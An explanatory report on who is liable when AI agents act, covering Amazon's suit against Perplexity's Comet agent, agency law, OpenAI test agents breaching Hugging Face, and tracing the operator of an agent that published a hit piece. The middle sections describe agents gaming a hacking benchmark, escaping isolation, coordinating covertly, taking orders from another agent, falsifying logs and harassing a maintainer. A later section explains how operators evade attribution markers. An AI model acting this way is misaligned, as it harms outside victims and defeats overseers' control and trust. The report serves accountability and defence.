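Perplexity argues that the Assistant works for the customer and so may go wherever the customer may go. Customer Experience Dive quotes Perplexity complaining that Amazon did not believe in people's "right to hire labor, to have an assistant or an employee". In court, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, Perplexity argued more narrowly that the only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by Comet's users.

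Amazon replied that customers may use their own accounts but cannot admit a company that Amazon has told to stay out. In its complaint, quoted in Insurance Journal (2025), Amazon argued that trespass by "code rather than a lockpick" was no less unlawful. It also raised the practical objections that the agent might not choose the best price or delivery option and that attackers might trick it into revealing customers' data. According to FindLaw, Perplexity suspected that Amazon was more worried about customers seeing fewer advertisements, which Amazon disputed.

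The comparison with an employee helps Perplexity less than it seems to, because a shop can still turn away a customer's employee. The customer's consent shows that the employee isn't misusing the customer's money or name, but it doesn't give the employee a right to be in the shop.

Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court accepted roughly this argument on 9 March 2026. According to FindLaw, she reasoned that Perplexity had entered password-protected accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's authorisation. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which a company kept accessing Facebook accounts with their users' permission after Facebook had blocked it and told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit compared this to someone borrowing a friend's key to a safe deposit box and bringing a shotgun to the bank. The bank can throw him out and ban him, whatever the owner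 of the box wants.

Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and to destroy the Amazon data they had obtained. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

### Who "accessed" Amazon

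At the appeal hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. In the Reuters report that Stockopedia republished, he added that much of the case "turns on the proper analogy". When the panel ruled on 4 August, it relied more on how Comet works. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the process, which is roughly this:

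1. The browser on the customer's own computer fetches a page from Amazon.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers with the customer's instruction.
3. Perplexity's servers send back the next operation, such as clicking a button.
4. The Assistant carries out the operation in the browser, which sends any new request to Amazon.

Amazon had sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian statute. Under the CFAA it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The panel took "access" to mean entering a computer system. Perplexity's servers never communicated with Amazon's, so Perplexity had probably not entered. The Assistant could not count as the one entering either, because the statute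 punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court as calling the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The customer was therefore probably the one who had accessed Amazon's computers.

The CFAA is also a criminal statute, and American courts resolve real ambiguities in criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. The judges worried that if Perplexity had violated the statute, prosecutors could charge its users with helping.

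The route the data takes is not a wholly convincing test of who entered. An intruder who remotely controls someone's office laptop may also never connect directly to the employer's servers, but nobody would say the laptop's owner had broken in. Comet's users differ from that owner because they asked Comet to shop for them. Their permission is a reason to treat them as the people who entered. It doesn't mean that Amazon had to admit Perplexity, and the Ninth Circuit did not decide that it did. The judges distinguished *Power Ventures* as a case mainly about authorisation and did not overrule it.

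Under this test, the answer also depends on where the browser runs. If Comet ran on Perplexity's computers, Perplexity's machines would be contacting Amazon, even if the customer typed the same request and received the same parcel. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the panel allowed for a different result with an agent that is more autonomous or communicates more directly with a site's servers.

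Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, comments beneath McCarthy's article that courts have long struggled to decide who acts online. In the *Cablevision* case, the court treated customers of a remote recording service as the makers of the recordings because they pressed the button. In *Ticketmaster v. RMG*, Ticketmaster won against the supplier of software that brokers used to buy scarce tickets. Goldman expects courts to examine how much a supplier does for its users, and to treat the supplier as the actor once it crosses a line that is still unclear.

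The panel also doubted that Amazon would suffer irreparable harm. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), one reason was that customers who chose to use the Assistant would blame it for a worse shopping experience. Amazon had offered little evidence against this prediction.

### Back to contract law

MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit denied Amazon's request to reconsider on 10 September. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) says the complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter a great deal if it concerns how Comet communicates with Amazon, because the August ruling depended on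 those facts. That ruling concerned only a provisional order, and no ruling on the new complaint was public by early December 2026, so no court has made a final decision on whether Perplexity did anything unlawful.

The Ninth Circuit noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, the day before it filed the amended complaint, and Constantin reports that Muse's users saw a notice stating that customers had agreed to Amazon's Conditions of Use. To hold Perplexity to those conditions, Amazon would have to show that Perplexity had accepted them too. Otherwise it could try tortious interference, a claim that someone wrongly induced another person to break a contract.

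A contract claim can succeed. According to Ropes & Gray, hiQ, a company that collected data from LinkedIn profiles, won a well-known CFAA ruling in the Ninth Circuit but later lost on LinkedIn's claim that it had breached the user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban.

Pursuing its own customers would be legally simpler for Amazon but terrible for its business. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* reports that Amazon at first suspended some customers' accounts, then reversed course. It also describes *Ryanair v. Booking*, in which a court refused to dismiss a claim that a company could be liable under the CFAA for directing or inducing someone else's unauthorised access. Amazon could try a similar argument against Perplexity, but it would first have to show that its own customers had broken a hacking law,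 a result the Ninth Circuit wanted to avoid.

### Principals, agents and employees

IAPP suggests that customers may be the more appropriate target because a principal is liable for an agent's conduct. This rule comes from the law of agency, which defines an agent as a person who agrees to act for another person, the principal, and under the principal's control.

Suppose a gallery owner sends her assistant, Ben, to an auction to buy a painting for at most $10,000. Ben has actual authority to do what she has told him to do and what he can reasonably infer she wants. If he buys the painting for $9,000, the gallery must pay.

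Apparent authority depends on what the principal has led outsiders to believe. If the owner has told the auction house that Ben buys for the gallery without mentioning a limit, the gallery must also pay if he bids $12,000. The owner can then claim against Ben for disobeying her. If Ben had neither kind of authority and the owner did not approve the purchase afterwards, the auction house would have to claim against Ben.

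An employer's liability for accidents, called vicarious liability, works differently. If Ben carelessly breaks a vase while collecting the painting, the gallery is liable because he was doing his job, however carefully the owner chose and trained him. Forbidding the conduct usually doesn't remove the liability. In *Limpus v. London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a driver obstructed a rival's bus against written orders, and his employer had to pay for the damage. One exception is when the employee has abandoned the job, and Yao applies this exception to agents that drift.

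The comparison with AI fails because Ben himself is liable in most of these situations and an AI agent cannot be. An AI agent is not a legal person, which is a human or an organisation that can own property, owe duties and appear in court as a party. It therefore cannot agree to act for anybody, and neither its principal nor an outsider can sue it for exceeding its authority. Vicarious liability also requires a wrong by the employee, and an AI agent has no duty of care to breach.

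Apparent authority applies most easily to AI agents, because it depends on what the principal conveys and what the outsider reasonably believes. If a shop tells customers that its AI agent can settle complaints, they can reasonably rely on its settlements. For vicarious liability, a court could ask whether a human who did the same thing would have been at fault. That test might work for carelessness, but it is harder to apply to wrongs that require a state of mind. Judge John Hinderaker raised this problem at the Perplexity hearing when he asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?"

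Legislatures could make AI systems legal persons, as they did with companies. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but the Commission never proposed one. Idaho and Utah have since ruled out legal personhood for AI by statute. But a victim would gain nothing from suing an agent with no money, and the agent's maker might escape liability by blaming it. Lawmakers could require each agent to have funds or insurance, but they could require the same of its supplier without making the software a person.

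### Contracts that nobody read

American contract law mostly avoided these problems before modern AI agents existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted. Under section 14, two programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the terms. A program and a person can also form one.

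UETA calls such a program an "electronic agent", but the rule doesn't depend on agency law. The official comments treat the program as a tool whose user is responsible for the results, so it doesn't matter whether the program consented to anything. The drafters anticipated that AI might make programs autonomous, and left it to the courts to adapt the definition.

A Comet user therefore cannot refuse to pay for a kettle merely because no human looked at the order. Other defences remain because section 14 leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary contract law, including the rules on mistake that mattered in *Quoine*. Under section 10, a person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's program can sometimes cancel, for example after ordering 100 kettles instead of 10 on a website that gave them no chance to correct the number. That rule does not clearly cover an error by the buyer's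 own agent.

If an attacker hides instructions on a web page and the agent follows them and places an order, it is also uncertain whose act the order is. The federal E-SIGN Act protects contracts made by electronic agents only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", but it does not define when an action is attributable.

### If the law treated AI agents as employees

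These rules cover a purchase an agent makes but not a break-in it commits along the way. One proposal would hold whoever deploys an AI agent vicariously liable for its acts, as if the agent were their employee. Schneier similarly suggests that an AI should count as its deployer's agent.

Under the proposal, a stranger whose address the shop's refund agent sent to the wrong customer would not have to prove that the shop was careless. The shop could not reduce its liability by replacing a clerk with software, or by pointing to an instruction that the agent had disregarded. Employers choose their staff, profit from their work and can insure against their mistakes, and most of this is also true of companies that deploy agents.

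It is much less true of a consumer such as Alice. Under the rule in *Limpus*, her instruction to ask first would probably not protect her, because the assistant was still trying to book her class when it broke into the cloud provider's servers. She would be liable for a break-in that she could neither foresee nor prevent, while the company that designed the assistant might owe nothing. Yao avoids this result, but only by comparing the agent to an independent contractor instead of an employee.

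The proposal also doesn't identify the employer when two parties direct the agent. A Comet customer chooses what to buy, and Perplexity's servers determine each click. English courts faced a similar problem with borrowed workers. In *Mersey Docks v. Coggins & Griffith* (1946), a harbour authority had hired out a crane and its driver to a cargo-handling firm, and the driver carelessly injured a man. Although the hire contract described the driver as the firm's employee, the House of Lords held the authority liable because the firm could tell the driver what to lift but not how to work the crane.

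By that reasoning, Perplexity would be the employer if the Assistant carelessly harmed somebody while shopping. This is compatible with the Ninth Circuit's decision, which concerned who had entered a computer and expressly left tort claims open. A court could therefore treat the customer as the person who visited Amazon and still hold Perplexity liable for harm the Assistant caused there.

A court can hold more than one employer liable for the same act. In *Viasystems v. Thermal Transfer* (2005), the English Court of Appeal held two firms equally liable for a worker who had flooded a factory, because both were supervising him. Applied to AI, this would let the victim claim from either the user or the supplier, who could then divide the loss according to what each controlled. The user might bear more of it when the task was harmful, and the supplier more when the agent chose a harmful method.

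That division would be hard to apply in the gym case, where it is unclear whether removing the person above Bird on the waitlist was the task or only a way to carry it out. Bird also set up the agent himself. If he counts as both user and supplier, he bears the whole loss, even though Anthropic trained the model that produced the cancellation request.

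## OpenAI's test models and the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing got past the isolation meant to contain them and entered other companies' systems, above all those of Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had trained the models, built the agents, set their tasks and run them, so it was the model developer, system provider, deployer and user. Unlike in the Perplexity case, there was no need to divide responsibility between a customer and a supplier. Yet it took nine days to find out whose agents they were and another five weeks to get a reasonably full account of the causes, and it is still unclear whether OpenAI is liable.

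### An intruder nobody could name

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of the company's production infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The intruder's log contained more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face first tried to analyse it with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. It then ran a freely downloadable model on its own computers.

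Hugging Face could use this log to reconstruct what the intruder had done and when. The thousands of actions, spread over many short-lived machines, suggested software working by itself. To Hugging Face, the agents seemed to be built on a security-research framework, which was nearly correct.

But it could not tell which model was behind the agents, or whose they were. It suggested either a commercial model with bypassed safeguards or an openly available model without restrictions. Both guesses wrongly assumed an outside attacker. The main model had never left OpenAI, which had reduced the safeguards itself. It is also hard to infer purpose from a log of actions, since stealing data to sell it can look the same as stealing data to pass a test. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

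OpenAI had the rest of the evidence without knowing it. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Two days later a security alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate some test agents, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored in an outside account. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the intrusion when OpenAI warned it, and its evidence included the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account.

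A server's name pointed the victim to OpenAI, but this clue was inconclusive because OpenAI could have been another victim whose server the intruder was passing through. The agents had also compromised parts of OpenAI's own network. The connection became convincing only when the two companies compared their records, and OpenAI announced it on 21 July.

### How OpenAI's account changed

In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) attributed the intrusion to "a combination of OpenAI models", including GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using, and "an even more capable pre-release model". Readers could easily have concluded that customers would soon get the second model too. A week later, OpenAI added that the second model was a research prototype never intended for release. Outsiders had little other information. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided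 journalists' questions, saying the company was still investigating.

OpenAI gave a fuller account on 26 August, in the technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI said the research model was the main driver and GPT-5.6 Sol played a lesser part. The two models were similar in scale, but OpenAI had trained the research model to be especially persistent and to work with other agents.

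METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, sent three researchers to OpenAI for a total of six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), estimates that the research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%.

Those percentages don't show how much of the intrusion each model caused. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent copied private data into a public dataset, and another read protected data using a credential it had got from other agents. The percentages also cannot show whether GPT-5.6 Sol would have got into Hugging Face without the research model. That question matters to OpenAI's customers because GPT-5.6 Sol is the model they could use, though with more safeguards than it had in the test.

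### Safeguards, impossible tasks and training

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. In each task, the agent has to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran them without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, the standing instructions its products use, or a second model that reviews risky actions.

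After the incident, OpenAI ran the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, and found that the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. This is good evidence that the missing safeguards mattered, but OpenAI could not have left all of them on, because the test consists of hacking and the filters would have blocked it.

Monitoring an agent, by contrast, need not limit what it can do. OpenAI already had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. It used the software on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the version it was using in August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

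The tasks also contributed. No OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. A task that no model had solved was therefore far more likely to come up than one of the other 700:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47 times.

This may be partly because an agent stops when it solves its task but keeps going when the task is impossible, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the discussion the longer they worked. According to METR, the benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks cannot be solved in the intended way. That is more than the 22% that no model had solved, perhaps because OpenAI's version of the test accepted a flag no matter how the agent had obtained it.

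Within hours of making contact with one another, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags. But their instructions said that they would fail if they used any method except the intended one, and the benchmark's published paper described a check for this. OpenAI had not included the check. If the agents had known this, they would have had no need to attack anyone. Instead, they kept looking for ways to get past a check that wasn't there, and that search led to the attack on Hugging Face.

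OpenAI's July account had emphasised the theft of test solutions. METR analysed 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. The main motive was learning about the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30, although METR warns that the two motives are hard to separate. An instruction meant to prevent cheating thus seems to have led to much more ambitious cheating. Without it, the agents might have submitted their calculated flags and stopped.

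OpenAI attributes its models' willingness to cheat to how they were trained. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it found a way to access the original, copied it and received the reward. OpenAI's later review found that cheating, probing of the surrounding systems and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication increased during training runs that contributed to the research model.

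Even so, OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The exact combination may well have been rare, but a tendency that increases during training is not a coincidence. The explanation also rests on OpenAI's own analysis, because METR's investigation did not cover training.

### Agents that took goals from one another

OpenAI had meant to keep these agents separate. Instead, about 1,200 of them found a shared place to leave messages and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in five days. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

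The message board began when an agent with an impossible task asked the others for ideas. Ten hours later it handed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which began assigning work. METR estimates that this second agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with the second agent, often through other agents.

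One episode shows how an agent's goal could change. An agent was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems when it wrote in its reasoning that the task did not cover a real company and that it should not do harm there. It paused, but another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent wrote, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and carried on.

The second agent had no authority to give permission. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and believes they carried the habit over to channels it had not approved. It also concedes that they did not consistently distrust goals from other agents. The message "GO" explains when the agent that received it went ahead, but that agent probably obeyed because of its training.

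Some agents wrote that the attack was unethical and left, and one vetoed a proposal to email a dataset's owner, calling it social engineering. But more than 90% of the 533 agents that were on the board before the attack soon joined in. METR found at most six agents whose reasoning mentioned alerting a human, and none of them did.

METR believes that the agents together reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent probably could not have reached alone. The message board clearly made the agents more capable. It is less clear that it made them willing to take such actions, because in May an agent in training had already used somebody else's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a file.

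Much of this evidence comes from the agents' written reasoning, which is as uncertain a guide here as in Alice's case. METR also relied heavily on AI to analyse the transcripts, because there were about 1,300 of them, far too many and too long for three people to read. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing, and METR could not rule out that it had been deliberately misleading. OpenAI also chose which dates METR could examine and could remove confidential information from the report, though METR says the report notes any omission important to its conclusions.

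The agents had also tampered with some of the records, and a provenance record is much weaker evidence if the agent it describes can alter it. In at least 96 transcripts, METR found false entries that made it look as if an agent had run one command when it had run another. The false entries were all small, obvious tests. OpenAI reports that no manipulation it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless these were different logs.

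### What OpenAI's staff had already seen

With only one company involved, any failure to pass on a warning was internal. OpenAI's August account gives this sequence:

| Date | What staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team noticed an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Those who led the July response did not know of the board or grasp what it meant |
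| 27 June | Responders traced an alert to ExploitGym agents that were using internal software as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of that software | OpenAI rebuilt it and fixed the known flaw, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

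If the May team and the July responders had worked for different companies, the second company could have argued that nobody had warned it. That argument is much weaker inside a single company, which is vicariously liable for its employees' carelessness. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an American appeals court went further and treated a bank as knowing everything its employees collectively knew, though other courts have been reluctant to establish criminal intent this way.

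It is harder to say which people at OpenAI were to blame. The on-call staff in June had the clearest opportunity to stop the test, but the problem seemed to be internal, and nobody had told them when an agent's behaviour was serious enough to end a run. OpenAI has since promised rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a test and who can approve a restart. These rules should prevent some incidents, and they would also make it easier to establish afterwards who was responsible for a decision.

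### Could OpenAI be liable?

On 3 August, Stan (2026) wrote in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that nobody could yet answer the question in its title. OpenAI's involvement was public knowledge by then, but it was unclear whether the company had broken a law or owed anyone compensation.

Mishcon de Reya, a British law firm, thinks the agents' actions would probably have fallen under the CFAA, the American hacking statute in the Perplexity case, if a human had performed them. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning about who "accessed" a computer would help OpenAI less than it helped Perplexity, because no customer had asked these agents to visit anything. Intent would be the main obstacle for a prosecutor, because OpenAI's staff wanted the models to hack, but only inside the test.

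Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (30 July 2026) discusses a very similar case, in which a security agent leaves the area where it has permission to work. The firm expects criminal intent to be difficult to prove, but adds that this could change if the operator had ignored earlier warnings or disabled safety controls. Four weeks later, OpenAI's report described warning signs that had not led the company to stop the tests for good, and safeguards that it had deliberately left off. A court can also treat people as knowing something if they deliberately avoided finding out, but a warning that never reached the right team doesn't fit that description.

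Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, suggest relying instead on the part of the CFAA that applies to a person who intentionally enters a computer without authorisation and, as a result, recklessly causes damage. They argue that it could be reckless to disable the safeguards on a model built to find software flaws while leaving it some connection to the outside world. It might well be, but recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the entry itself must still be intentional.

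One of their precedents, the conviction of Robert Morris, has the same limitation. In 1988 Morris released a self-copying program that spread across American computer networks and did far more damage than he had expected. An appeals court upheld his conviction, but he had meant his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI had tried to keep its agents out of them.

The difficulty also arises in the UK. Mishcon de Reya points out that the country's computer misuse law, which dates from 1990, may leave a gap because it is unclear whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can do such harm is, or should be, an offence. Cohen and colleagues note that a June executive order in the United States told prosecutors to give priority to computer crime committed with AI. Such an order can change which cases prosecutors pursue, but they still have to prove the same things.

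A civil claim looks more promising. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that suits over such incidents would most likely depend on negligence. Foreseeability was a serious problem in the case of Alice's booking assistant, but it should be a much smaller one here. OpenAI isolated its test agents partly to prevent unauthorised network activity, so it had foreseen that type of risk.

The argument would instead be about whether OpenAI took enough care. OpenAI could say that it had tested the isolation and that the agents got out through previously unknown flaws. Hugging Face could answer that agents had taken control of the same internal software only days earlier, and that OpenAI restarted the tests two days after discovering this. It could also point to the monitoring software. OpenAI already used this precaution elsewhere, as Railway did with its 48-hour delay, so it is hard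 to call impractical.

According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), a central dispute is whether strict liability or negligence should apply to companies' agents. The comparison with *Rylands v. Fletcher* is stronger here than for a booking assistant, because OpenAI gathered something dangerous for its own purposes and tried to contain it, and it escaped and harmed somebody else. A court might still hesitate to apply a rule about reservoirs and neighbouring land to stolen data and the cost of rebuilding servers.

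The choice of liability rule would also affect what companies disclose. In a negligence case, much of Hugging Face's best evidence would come from a report that OpenAI chose to publish. METR admits it was aware while drafting its own report that it might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators. Under strict liability, a company would have less reason to hide its carelessness, since it would have to pay anyway, but more reason to hide that the agents were its own, at least when the victim could not find that out alone.

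In July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, publicly asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources to build cyber defences, and for the details of the attack to be released, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. By then, OpenAI had given Hugging Face special access to its models for defensive work. Clyde & Co wrote in *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026) that it was too early to tell whether anyone had broken the law. Two members of Congress cited the incident when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, though *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill's reporting duty would not cover structured testing.

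### Anthropic's disclosure

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review the records of its own hacking tests, and on 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. Cohen and colleagues report that Anthropic blamed a configuration error, which had left some test environments connected to the internet although the models had been told they were offline. A model told it is offline has some reason to treat any computer it can reach as part of the exercise, so the human mistake explains more of the harm than it does in OpenAI's case. Lowenstein Sandler, an American law firm, compares the two disclosures with a third, from the UK's AI Security Institute on 4 August, and warns that treating them as the same failure would lead to the wrong remedies.

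Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's case had not noticed anything, so they depended on Anthropic to search its own records and tell them. Hugging Face, by contrast, knew that it had an intruder to look for.

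## Agents whose owner is unknown, and ways to trace them

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. Shambaugh recognised at once that the author was an agent, and he could read everything it had posted, but he could not find out who was running it.

### A rejected contribution

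The agent had an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and discuss changes to it. Willison (2026) recounts that the agent offered matplotlib a small speed improvement and Shambaugh closed the request. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes his explanation that coding agents had been sending matplotlib a surge of poor contributions, so the project accepted new code only if a human took part and could show that they understood it.

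The agent then wrote and published a post of about 1,100 words that accused Shambaugh of prejudice and gatekeeping, and linked to it in the discussion. Shambaugh says in his series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) that the agent's post contained obvious factual errors. The agent later posted an apology but left the attack online. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog.

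### Who ran it, and did anyone order the attack?

Nothing in the agent's posts showed whose computer it ran on or which company's model it used. It was also unclear whether a person had told it to retaliate. An OpenClaw agent's personality comes from a text file called a "soul" document. Both the agent and its operator can edit this file, so even a copy of it might not show who had written the aggressive parts.

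The best public evidence was the agent's activity on GitHub. With help from a reader, Shambaugh found that the agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours in. This pattern is good evidence that software was running the account, but much weaker evidence that nobody ordered the attack, because an operator could have sent the agent a message at any time.

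Shambaugh argued that it mattered less than people thought whether somebody had ordered the post or the agent had written it on its own. Either somebody had an easy way to harass strangers, or software had attacked a person who was in its way, and both were bad. This argument is reasonable if the aim is to prevent the next attack, but the distinction matters a great deal for blame. Somebody who ordered the post is responsible for it much as somebody who typed it would be, while somebody who left an agent unsupervised may only have been careless. One reader objected to Shambaugh's argument on roughly these grounds, adding that the uncertainty lets people pass off deliberate misconduct as a software error.

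Nobody had put their name to the agent's post, but in a second incident that week readers knew whom to criticise because a reporter had published the text. The news site Ars Technica covered the story with quotations that Shambaugh had never said or written. His blog blocks AI agents, and he guessed that a chatbot had invented the quotations because it could not read the posts. Ars Technica admitted that the quotations came from AI, and its reporter apologised and took responsibility.

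### The operator's account

Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. The Decoder reports that the operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software. The operator had given the agent its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine and had switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

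The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. They had told the agent to blog often, and when it reported comments on its code, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". Its soul document included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Your a scientific programming God!" The misspelling in the second line suggests that a person wrote at least that one. The operator did not know when "Don't stand down" had appeared.

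Shambaugh had earlier asked anyone claiming to run the agent to prove it by posting a unique key from one of its accounts. The operator's statement appeared on the agent's blog, which is similar evidence that they controlled the agent. The statement could still be false, because the operator had an obvious reason to play down their part and no outsider has the agent's full logs.

Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the attack without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an agent. On those figures, there is only a 25% chance that any person intended the attack, which is too low for a civil claim that depends on intent. Negligence would be easier to argue. In American defamation law, a private person must usually prove at least carelessness about whether a statement was true, and the operator denied intent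 by saying they had not looked, which is close to admitting carelessness.

Shambaugh would still need somebody to sue. The AI Incident Database's *MJ Rathbun* page lists an "Unknown deployer". Shambaugh called the agent "untraceable", which was true for a private person with a web browser, but a court could have ordered GitHub to hand over the agent's account records. These might not have helped much, because the operator had kept the agent's accounts separate from their own. Shambaugh found a few clues to the operator's location but did not publish them, to avoid a witch hunt.

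### Marking what the agent reads

The company that hosts an agent's model, meaning the one whose computers run it, usually knows which account is paying. The victim knows what the agent did. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way to connect the two, which Hugging Face lacked when OpenAI's agents broke in. They call the problem "agent attribution", though it covers only identification. Applied to MJ Rathbun, the method would work like this:

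1. Shambaugh reports the attack to an authority that model hosts have agreed to deal with, such as the police or GitHub's abuse team.
2. The authority puts an unusual code, such as RMA-7T4Q19, into something the agent will read. A reply to its code request would do. The authority notes when the agent reads it.
3. The agent's software passes the reply to the model, so the host's log now contains the code alongside the operator's account.
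4. The authority sends the code and a narrow time window to every participating host, and each one searches the sessions that were active then.
5. The host that finds the code can warn or suspend the account, or identify its holder if the law requires it.

The authority asks every company that hosts models, so it doesn't need to know which one hosts this agent's model. It must, however, put the code where the agent will read it. If the agent doesn't accept messages, the authority has to guess where it will go next and leave the code there. If the authority guesses wrong, it finds nothing, but it doesn't incriminate anyone else.

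In tests on simulated conversations and hacking exercises, the search recovered every code that Chocron and colleagues had planted. The method is more likely to fail earlier, when the agent's software removes the code before the model receives it. Even when another language model first extracted the text of web pages, the best-placed visible codes reached the agent's model more than 60% of the time.

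### Operators who try to hide

An operator who expects such a search can have another program paraphrase everything the agent reads, which destroys the code. Chocron and colleagues therefore also tested markers based on meaning and style, such as a phone caller's mood and the way they frame a topic. The authority picks a few such properties at random from a long list and works them into the text. The combination is rarer than any single property. The host counts how many appear in each session and reports a match if the count exceeds a threshold.

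The table shows the results with five properties. In the "targeted rewriting" column, the operator knows the whole list and rewrites any listed property that appears, but doesn't know which five the authority chose.

| Setting | Properties needed for a match | Found, no evasion | Found after paraphrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions matched by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
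| Web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Targeted rewriting nearly defeats the method in conversations, but using nine properties helps. In one test with nine properties, the host still found 84.7% of the rewritten conversations. Rewriting also doubled the text's length and removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers, which may deter a fraudster whose agent has to keep track of victims' names. The operator could instead discard every message that might be marked, but in one test this discarded 84% of ordinary conversations.

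These figures come from favourable conditions. A language model wrote the test conversations, and only 150 unmarked hacking sessions were available to measure mistaken matches. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made the markers easier to detect.

### False accusations

A false-match rate of 1.5% sounds low, but a large host may have thousands of sessions active at once. Suppose there are 10,000 conversations in the time window besides the one the authority wants. About 150 innocent ones would match. A stricter version of the test, which needs six properties out of nine, had a false-match rate of 0.2% and found the right conversation 79% of the time. That still leaves about 20 innocent matches, so the chance that any particular match is the right one is

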